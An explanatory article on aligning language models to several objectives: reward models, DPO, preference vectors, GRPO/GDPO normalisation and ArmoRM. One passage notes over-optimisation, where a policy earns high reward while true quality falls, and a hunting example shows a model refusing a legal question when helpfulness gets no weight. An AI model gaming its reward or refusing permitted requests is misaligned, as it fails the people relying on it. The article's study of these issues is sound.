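# Aligning a language model to several objectives: one reward model, combined logits or merged weights

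## What does it mean to align a model to several objectives?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a very large body of text makes it good at continuing a passage, but a model with only this training is not yet a good assistant and may respond to a question by rambling or repeating the prompt. So developers train it further on evidence of which responses people prefer. In this literature, alignment means both this further training and its intended result, a model that responds the way people want.

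People want a language model to meet several objectives at once, and these objectives conflict. Lee, Cho and Park note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) that helpfulness rewards thorough, detailed answers, so it conflicts with humour and with harmlessness, which rewards safety and politeness. Users also disagree about the right balance. A children's tutoring company and a novelist writing a crime scene would probably want different balances. Multi-objective alignment tries to build a model, or a family of models, that provides whichever balance someone asks for. Nearly all of it builds on the mathematics for a single objective.

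### One objective

The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r(x,y), which should be higher for better responses. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into this number.

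The scores have to come from somewhere, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The training data are therefore pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

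P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. For one pair, with y_c the chosen and y_r the rejected response, that means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

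If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the reward model scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

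With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest possible reward. Developers add a brake. The usual objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, which is the starting point for alignment training and has usually already been fine-tuned on example answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the reference model would seldom write. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

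The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Far from that text, the policy can produce poor responses that score highly. This is called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

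π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or, without the constant, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses to x, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why the solution holds, let π* denote the right-hand side. The objective for one prompt can then be rewritten as −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

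The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and B earns 2 points more reward. The solution then gives B a probability of 0.93 with β = 0.5, 0.65 with β = 1 and 0.29 with β = 4. As β grows, the reward has less influence and the solution moves closer to the reference model.

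Nobody can apply the formula directly to real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues developed a simpler method, DPO (direct preference optimisation). They solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x), and substitute this into the Bradley-Terry loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the policy can learn from the pairs without a separate reward model.

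### Several objectives and a preference vector

Now let there be k objectives, each with its own reward r₁, …, r_k. A preference vector w = (w₁, …, w_k) states how much each of them counts; its entries are non-negative and sum to one. The standard way to use it is to add up the rewards,

r_w(x,y) = w₁·r₁(x,y) + … + w_k·r_k(x,y),

and to put r_w where r stood in the KL-penalised objective. Everything above carries over unchanged. For each w there is a best policy, and it is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_w(x,y)/β).

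The weights apply to the raw scores, so they don't directly show how much each objective counts. If the harmlessness scores spread ten times as widely as the helpfulness scores, a vector of (0.5, 0.5) gives harmlessness far more influence than helpfulness.

When objectives conflict, no single policy is best on all of them, so the goal becomes a set of policies. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. For a result on the front, any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. Suppose four policies have average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) and (1,2). The last is off the front, since (2,2) is more helpful and just as harmless. The other three are on the front, and the choice between them depends on how much helpfulness someone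 is willing to give up for harmlessness.

A policy that maximises a weighted sum with every weight above zero is on the Pareto front, because any policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher weighted sum. A zero weight weakens this guarantee, as Lee and colleagues observe, because it may then be possible to improve on the ignored objective without doing worse on the others. The KL penalty also complicates the guarantee slightly, since closeness to the reference model must also be traded off against the rewards.

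Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a real language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that better data, a better starting model or a better algorithm would move it outward, so we can only describe the front that a given training procedure reaches. The "Pareto fronts" in this literature are of that kind, drawn through the results of the methods being compared.

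The weighted sum is only one convention. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one primary objective and requires the others to stay above adjustable thresholds. But most work on merging, decoding and steerable reward models uses the weighted sum as its target.

### Why not train one policy for each preference vector?

Training a separate model for each preference vector is the straightforward solution, and researchers use it as a yardstick, but it takes a lot of computing time. Lee and colleagues tried it on a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, with two objectives and eleven preference vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The eleven training runs took 101.94 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one specialist per objective, a model trained for that objective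 alone. Its two runs took 18.53 hours. Each run took about 9.3 hours with either method, so the difference comes entirely from the number of runs.

That number grows quickly with more objectives. In the same steps of 0.1, three objectives have 66 possible preference vectors and four have 286, compared with one specialist per objective. At 9.3 hours a run, training the 66 policies would take over 600 hours, and each would be a separate model to store and serve. A coarser grid saves money but may miss what a user wants, because small changes in preference can change the best solution considerably, as Rame and colleagues stress.

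Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that developers can list the objectives, often fewer than five, but cannot bound the preferences of all users. Xie, Ban and colleagues add in *UniARM* (2026) that those preferences also shift over time. A policy trained for one weighting of the objectives is of little use to a user whose preferences have since changed.

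### Three places to combine objectives

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weights with a user who asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, geese, turkeys and larger game, and adds that hunting is an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and tells the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." The request is legal in most places, so this refusal is not ideal by ordinary standards, but it is consistent with a preference vector that gives helpfulness no weight.

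These three responses come from a single preference-conditioned model, which takes the preference vector as an input, here as a line of text at the start of the prompt. Its training combined the objectives in the scores. Other methods combine them in the logits or the weights.

Combining scores means scoring a response on each objective and adding the weighted scores. Suppose the plain list scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the list with legal advice 2.5 and 2, and the refusal 0 and 3. Equal weights give totals of 1.5, 2.25 and 1.5, so training pushes the policy towards the list with advice. With 0.9 of the weight on helpfulness, the plain list has the highest total, at 2.7 against 2.45 and 0.3. With 0.9 on harmlessness, the refusal does. The scores may come from separate reward models or from one reward model with several outputs. In both cases, training builds the trade-off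 into the policy, and changing it in an ordinary policy requires new training.

Logits are the raw scores from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, and they can be combined while the response is being generated. Suppose two specialist models are given the question about hunting. The helpfulness specialist gives the highest probability to "Some" as the opening word, while the harmlessness specialist gives it to "I'm". A weighted sum of their log-probabilities determines which word is used, and the process repeats for every later token.

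Weight merging comes before the question arrives. Developers average the parameters of the two specialists in the proportions of the preference vector and get one network, which then answers alone. ("Weights" is an unlucky word here, since it also names the entries of the preference vector. In "weight merging" it means the parameters.)

| Where the objectives meet | What developers train for k objectives | What runs during generation |
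| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | one ordinary policy per preference vector | one policy |
| Logits | k specialists | k specialists |
| Weights | k specialists | one merged policy |

The table shows the plain versions. A preference-conditioned model changes its first row, since a single training run then serves all preference vectors.

### Scoring a response or scoring the next token

Another way to combine objectives at the logits is to keep the policy frozen and steer it with reward models. Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to this because they are trained on complete responses and give one score at the end. Steering requires choosing among many thousands of possible next tokens while the response is still incomplete.

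Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, describe two earlier ways round this. One applies the reward model to the unfinished response anyway, which gives unreliable scores, since it never saw fragments in training. The other completes the response once for every candidate token and scores the results, which is accurate but very slow. GenARM itself uses an autoregressive reward model, which scores every possible next token directly. It has the form of a language model, with its own next-token distribution π_r, and the reward of a response is the sum of its token scores:

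r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. The training data and the Bradley-Terry loss stay the same, apart from a scaling constant. The labels still concern whole responses, and the reward model has to work out for itself which tokens earned them. In the example that Xu and colleagues show, a reward model trained for harmlessness gives high scores to "respect" and "kind" in one answer, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in another.

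An autoregressive reward model, in this sense, scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position in one pass. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers use for reasoning tasks and which estimate at each token of a solution how likely the final answer is to be correct. These models also produce a number at every token, but they score only the tokens already written, so comparing candidates for the next position would require running the model on each one in turn.

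Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities, which can never be positive, does not change the best policy. Subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x,z)), where the sum runs over all responses z, from any reward r(x,y) gives a proper log-probability. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, and shifts of that kind change neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the KL-penalised solution. The proof concerns only what such a reward model can represent, so how well one learns the token scores from labels on whole responses has to be tested by experiment.

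### Measuring a set of results

To compare methods, researchers run each one with a range of preference vectors and score the responses with reward models. Each vector gives one point, whose coordinates are the average rewards on each objective. The researchers then summarise the points with two numbers.

Hypervolume (HV) is the size of the region that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. With two objectives, it is an area. In the earlier example with results (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), if the reference point is (0,0), each result dominates the rectangle between itself and the origin. These rectangles overlap, so it is easiest to add the area in strips. The region is 3 high between 0 and 1 on the helpfulness axis, 2 high between 1 and 2, and 1 high between 2 and 3, so the hypervolume is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Adding the dominated result (1,2) would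 leave it at 6.

Hypervolume depends on the reference point, as *APEX* (2026) notes. Measured from (1,1), the same three results have a hypervolume of 1, all of it from the middle result. So hypervolumes are comparable only when the reference point and the reward models are the same. Rame and colleagues also measure in the opposite direction, from an ideal point down to the front, and lower is better in their figures.

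Mean inner product (MIP) takes into account which result came back for which request. For each preference vector, multiply the weights by the rewards obtained under that vector and add up; then average over the vectors. Suppose the user requests (0,1), (0.5,0.5) and (1,0), with helpfulness first, and gets (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) respectively. The three products are

- 0·1 + 1·3 = 3
- 0.5·2 + 0.5·2 = 2
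- 1·3 + 0·1 = 3

and their mean is 2.67.

Swapping the two extreme results gives (3,1) to the user who asks for pure harmlessness and (1,3) to the user who asks for pure helpfulness. The set of points has not changed, so the hypervolume is still 6, but the products are now 1, 2 and 1, and the mean inner product (MIP) falls to 1.33. Hypervolume measures the quality of the front, while MIP also depends on whether users get the trade-off they requested. MIP rises with the general level of the rewards too. Adding one point to every reward raises it by exactly one, with no change in how well the model follows instructions.

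The two metrics can also rank algorithms differently in real experiments. The tests published with *LibMOON* (2024), a software library for multi-objective optimisation, include a comparison of twelve methods on a synthetic problem. An algorithm that maximises the hypervolume directly reached the highest value, 0.286, while another algorithm, EPO, reached 0.283. But the average angle between the preference vector and the result was 34 degrees for the first algorithm and 0.05 degrees for EPO.

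In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) balanced helpfulness against harmlessness on a seven-billion-parameter language model, using eleven preference vectors. GenARM, which has one autoregressive reward model per objective, had a hypervolume of 99.34, higher than the logit-combining method of Shi and colleagues (89.96) and Rewarded Soups (69.79). But it had the lowest mean inner product of the three, at 0.80, compared with 2.15 for the logit-combining method and 1.40 for Rewarded Soups. Lin and colleagues attribute this to GenARM's reward models being trained separately, which means they may conflict when their scores are added during generation.

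## How can one reward model score several objectives?

Combining objectives in the scores requires a score for each of them. Separate reward models can supply these, but then several full-sized networks have to read every response. A multi-objective reward model reads it once. Like an ordinary reward model, it works from the internal state at the last token, a list of numbers h(x,y), but its final linear layer computes one score per objective:

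r_i(x,y) = v_i·h(x,y), for i = 1, …, k.

Here v_i is a list of learned numbers as long as h, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The objectives share the rest of the network, called the backbone, which contains nearly all the parameters.

The usual training data are ratings. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contractors rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on a scale from 0 to 4. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted scores and the ratings s_i:

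loss = Σ_i (r_i(x,y) − s_i)².

If a response has ratings of 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5 and 1.2, these two attributes add 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 to the loss. This is ordinary regression, so researchers call these models regression reward models.

A single Bradley-Terry score, by contrast, is learned from comparisons, so it has no fixed zero point. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the best Bradley-Terry model scored responses in a standard test set from −33.5 to 2.7. Regression scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a 3 for helpfulness means "mostly helpful" on any prompt. A developer can therefore discard every training example that scores below 3, but a fixed cutoff like this makes no sense with Bradley-Terry scores.

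Comparisons and ratings also each contain information that the other lacks. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 can get the same comparison label as a pair rated 2 and 3, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Conversely, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

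### ArmoRM, step by step

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, short for "absolute-rating multi-objective reward model". They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that other researchers had trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, and froze its weights. They added a linear layer with 19 outputs on top and fitted it to ratings from eight datasets. Five outputs predict ratings of HelpSteer's attributes. Five more predict GPT-4's ratings of overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in the UltraFeedback dataset. Of the rest, one covers safety, five concern code, and three predict general quality scores from other datasets.

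These datasets use different scales, so the researchers rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. No response has all 19 ratings, and the loss skips the missing ones. Since the backbone never changes, they could save its internal states once and fit the 19 outputs on an ordinary processor.

Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, so any combination with positive weights would favour long answers. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

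r_i′ = r_i − λ_i·r_verbose.

The researchers chose each λ_i so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. With linear correlation, λ_i would be the slope of the line that predicts r_i from verbosity. Suppose helpfulness rises by 0.4 for each point of verbosity. A response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity then gets a corrected score of 0.8 − 0.4·0.5 = 0.6.

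The correction works on average over one dataset, UltraFeedback. When a long answer is better, the correction removes credit the answer deserved. A policy trained on the corrected score may also write responses unlike those in UltraFeedback, and the correlation could return.

The last part is a gating network, which sets the weights of the objectives. It is a small network that takes the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 non-negative numbers g_i(x) that sum to one. The final reward is

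R(x,y) = g₁(x)·r₁′(x,y) + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉′(x,y).

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and safety, and two responses score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.95). If the prompt is about algebra and the gate returns weights of (0.9, 0.1), the rewards are 0.83 and 0.37, so the helpful response gets the higher reward. If the prompt is about weapons and the gate returns (0.2, 0.8), the rewards are 0.34 and 0.82, so the safe response does. Fixed weights would give one of these prompts an unsuitable balance.

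No user chooses the gate's output, although it resembles a preference vector. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons, keeping everything else frozen, so the weights it outputs reflect what the pooled annotators preferred on similar prompts. A reward model that follows weights chosen by a user needs a different design.

In 2024 the standard test was RewardBench, which gives a reward model pairs of responses and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. On Chat Hard, the category that pairs good answers with excellent ones, it scored 76.8 against 65.1. A separate model of the same size, which reads both responses together and picks one, scored 85.7 overall and 65.8 on Chat Hard. ArmoRM almost equalled a 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA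 model, at 89.3. (These totals include a half-weighted category of older tests that later papers leave out. Without it, ArmoRM has 90.8 and the NVIDIA model 92.0.)

The gain over the backbone is large, but several things changed at once: the ratings, the verbosity correction, the gate and the comparisons used to train it. The published comparison doesn't separate their effects, so it is hard to say how much the gate contributed.

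In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say RewardBench is no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, because the best score above 95% and some labels have artefacts. Part of Chat Hard, for instance, relies on GPT-4 to judge which response is better. ArmoRM learned partly from GPT-4's ratings, so some of its advantage there may come from agreeing with GPT-4.

On two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the best published reward models had reached only 70.1% and 64.3%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on new data and reached 82.4% and 73.7%, each with a different model. By September 2025, the reward models in *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had reached 86.2% and 81.4%. The Bradley-Terry results show that a reward model can score well without several outputs. They aren't evidence against multi-objective design itself,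 because the models had 70 billion parameters.

### Ratings, comparisons or both

The quality of the ratings matters a lot. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each response, and they excluded about half of all annotations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the resulting 10,000 or so response pairs scored 88.8 on RewardBench's main categories, compared with 66.1 for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer.

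It is less clear that predicting several attributes makes a reward model more accurate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected comparisons for the HelpSteer2 responses to train both types of reward model on the same prompts and responses. Annotators also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair by this rating gives strong preferences more influence.

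| Training of a 70-billion-parameter model | RewardBench |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The differences between the two regression models and the weighted Bradley-Terry model are too small to mean much. On this evidence, the four extra attributes describe a response more fully but don't improve the ranking. Training on one kind of label and then the other helped a little, which fits the idea that the two kinds contain different information.

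Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, go further and train both kinds of output together. Their model, SMORM, has a Bradley-Terry output r_s and several attribute outputs on one backbone, and training minimises the sum of the two losses:

loss = −log σ(r_s(x,y_c) − r_s(x,y_r)) + Σ_i (r_i(x′,y′) − s_i)².

The symbols x′ and y′ indicate that the rated responses may come from different prompts than the comparisons, which helps because comparisons are much easier to collect than good ratings. Both losses also train the backbone, whereas ArmoRM's attribute outputs have to use internal states that earlier training formed for one overall score.

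Joint training helps the attribute outputs most. In a seven-billion-parameter model, training on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, rather than on the ratings alone, raised these outputs' RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 and their RM-Bench score from 52.0 to 64.4. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an eight-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4. It used 20,000 rated responses, while ArmoRM used about 585,000.

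Joint training also seems to reduce over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues trained small policies against different reward models and scored the responses with a larger "gold" reward model, a stand-in for human judgement. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the gold score rose slowly and then fell while the training reward kept rising. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising, even when the reward came only from SMORM's Bradley-Terry output. Because the gold model is itself a reward model, higher gold scores don't necessarily mean that people would prefer the responses.

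Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem as an explanation, but it doesn't show that a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees decent attribute scores. The theorem is that, for some constants c and ε, the average attribute score is at least c·r_s(x,y) − ε, where r_s is the Bradley-Terry score. Both scores are linear functions of the same internal state, which is assumed to be bounded, so for any c, a large enough ε makes the inequality true. The bound is useful only if ε is small, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

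NVIDIA's researchers have since moved away from a fixed list of attributes. HelpSteer3-Preference consists of about 40,000 comparisons between responses. For *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract yes-or-no principles, such as "clarity of guidance", from annotators' written comments, and kept 1,414 distinct ones. Their reward model takes a principle as text and scores whether the response satisfies it. Adding an objective therefore requires writing a new principle, whereas ArmoRM would need a new output and ratings to train it.

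### Why equal weights may not give equal influence

Equal weights favour the objective whose scores spread more widely, and standardising the scores can correct this. To standardise a score, we subtract the objective's average and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and their harmlessness scores spread ten times as widely as their helpfulness scores, with standard deviations of 11.2 and 1.12.

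| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights, raw scores | Equal weights, standardised scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 0.00 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 16.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 11.0 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 40 | 20.5 | 0.00 |

The raw totals rank the responses D, B, C, A, the same order as harmlessness alone. D wins despite being the least helpful response, although both objectives have a weight of 0.5. With standardised scores, B wins, and it is second best on both objectives.

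If the scores r₁ and r₂ are uncorrelated, the variance of their weighted sum w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ is w₁²·σ₁² + w₂²·σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. With equal weights and σ₂ = 10·σ₁, helpfulness (r₁) accounts for about 1% of the variance.

Dividing each score by a fixed standard deviation has the same effect as changing its weight. In the table, weights of 10/11 and 1/11 on the raw scores would give the same ranking as equal weights on the standardised scores.

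A shared rating scale doesn't solve the problem. All HelpSteer2 ratings run from 0 to 4, but their standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and only 0.65 for coherence, because nearly all the responses are coherent. Wang, Dong and colleagues combine their model's outputs as

0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence,

with no weight on complexity or verbosity. The weight on coherence is 69% of the weight on helpfulness. If the predictions spread like the ratings, though, coherence has only 35% as much influence on the total.

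These weights were chosen because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also searches for the best weights for each model, since RewardBench accepts only one score per response. Choosing the weights on the same prompts used for evaluation somewhat inflates the RewardBench result.

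Wang, Dong and colleagues standardised the combined score before training a policy. This sets the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty but leaves the balance between the attributes unchanged. Changing that balance requires standardising each attribute's score before adding them together.

### Normalising each reward during reinforcement learning

The order of these two steps also matters in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. With several rewards, developers commonly add them first and standardise the total. In the example above, response D would get the highest advantage, because standardising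 the total doesn't change how much each reward contributes to it relative to the others. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning musical scores into programs, also describes how a reward with high variance can dominate the total, regardless of the weights the developers intended.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their algorithm standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results with their weights:

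A_j = Σ_i w_i·(r_ij − mean_i)/sd_i,

where r_ij is reward i for response j, and the mean and standard deviation are those of reward i in the group. A final standardisation over the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. In the example, this gives the ranking in the table's last column, with B on top.

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses distinctions between different combinations of rewards. In an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, the totals are 0 and 1 if the first response fails both tests and the second passes one. They are 0 and 2 if the second passes both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so passing two tests counts no more than passing one. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

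Another of their examples doesn't work when the rewards have equal weights. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. GDPO does too, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that its advantages would be non-zero. The rewards cancel in this way whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant total.

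Conflicting rewards cause another problem for GRPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when one reward tends to fall as another rises, the total may hardly vary, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation amplifies noise. Two responses with totals of 5.00 and 5.01 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if the totals were 0 and 10.

GDPO has a similar problem when scores barely differ. If all the responses to an innocent question score between 0.98 and 0.99 for harmlessness, standardising gives these trivial differences as much weight as large differences in helpfulness. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this only helps when the spread is about as small as the constant.

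Separate standardisation therefore changes the objective. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that summing first makes responses with the same weighted total indistinguishable, and treats this as a loss of information. But if the weighted sum is the goal, those responses are equally good and need not be distinguished. GDPO in effect sets new weights for each prompt, depending on how much the current responses differ, so it no longer aims at the fixed reward r_w, though it may well be a better way to train.

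The experimental results mostly favour GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted responses, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also trained another small model on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. It solved 29.4% of the problems from AIME, a difficult competition, with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. On easier problems the gap was often small, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. The rewards in these experiments were automatic checks, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to learned scores for helpfulness or harmlessness.

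Even after normalisation, the weights may not control the outcome. In the mathematics experiment, the length limit was much easier to learn than correctness. For a seven-billion-parameter model, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers, which is one of several alternatives to a plain weighted sum.

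### Do named outputs make the reward interpretable?

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that named objectives let people see why a response scored well. For example, if 60% of a score came from length, someone could notice and remove that contribution. ArmoRM does let people list every output, its weight and its contribution to the total, which they can't do with a single Bradley-Terry score.

The names are less informative when the outputs overlap. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so a model that learns them well will produce two nearly identical scores. Moving weight from one to the other would hardly change the ranking, and a large contribution from "correctness" could equally be called helpfulness. Some labels are also noisy. Even after filtering, Wang, Dong and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.79 for helpfulness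 but only 0.43 for coherence, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

An objective with a large gate weight in ArmoRM may still have little influence on which response wins if its scores vary little. The verbosity correction also changes what the scores mean. The "honesty" score that enters the total, for example, is GPT-4's predicted honesty rating minus a multiple of predicted verbosity.

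The gate creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to study the network's internals. In a reward model with one linear output, the reward is v·h(x,y), so the list of numbers v is a fixed direction in the space of internal states, and moving along it raises the reward. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, uses this direction as the basis for all its methods. For ArmoRM, substituting the formulas above gives

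R(x,y) = [Σ_i g_i(x)·(v_i − λ_i·v_verbose)]·h(x,y),

leaving out constants. The expression in square brackets is again a direction, but it depends on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt can still be compared along one direction, while no single direction represents the final reward across prompts. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 output directions as an approximation for some analyses and keeps the outputs separate for others.

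The directions for different qualities also point roughly the same way. Nadaf compared the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork, a reward model with a single output. However, ArmoRM shows some sign of specialisation. For each quality, Nadaf listed the ten network components that contributed most to the score. For any two qualities, the components on both lists made up 43–67% of those on either list in ArmoRM, and 82–100% in Skywork.

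A large contribution doesn't show that a component matters causally. Nadaf tested this by replacing each component's activity on the better response with its activity on the worse one and measuring how much the reward changed. In ArmoRM, the sizes of the contribution and this effect were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.03. In Skywork, the correlation was −0.26. These numbers are only suggestive, because the test used one pair of responses for each of three qualities, and the average direction used for ArmoRM may account for some of the mismatch. Still, anyone who uses ArmoRM's named outputs to explain a reward should check the explanation by editing the response and seeing whether the reward changes as expected.

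## What does a weighted sum of objectives leave out?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither A nor B dominates C, because A is less harmless and B is less helpful. But no preference vector makes C the best response. If helpfulness has weight w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C, and the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

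A weighted sum can only select responses on or above the straight line between A and B. At (0.4, 0.4), C lies below that line, in a dent in the front. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would win at equal weights. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the same problem in Deep-Sea Treasure, a small benchmark game in which the player trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In a version with a dented front, learning with a weighted sum found only the extreme solutions, while an algorithm that tracks the whole front found most of the solutions on it.

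### Does randomising solve the problem?

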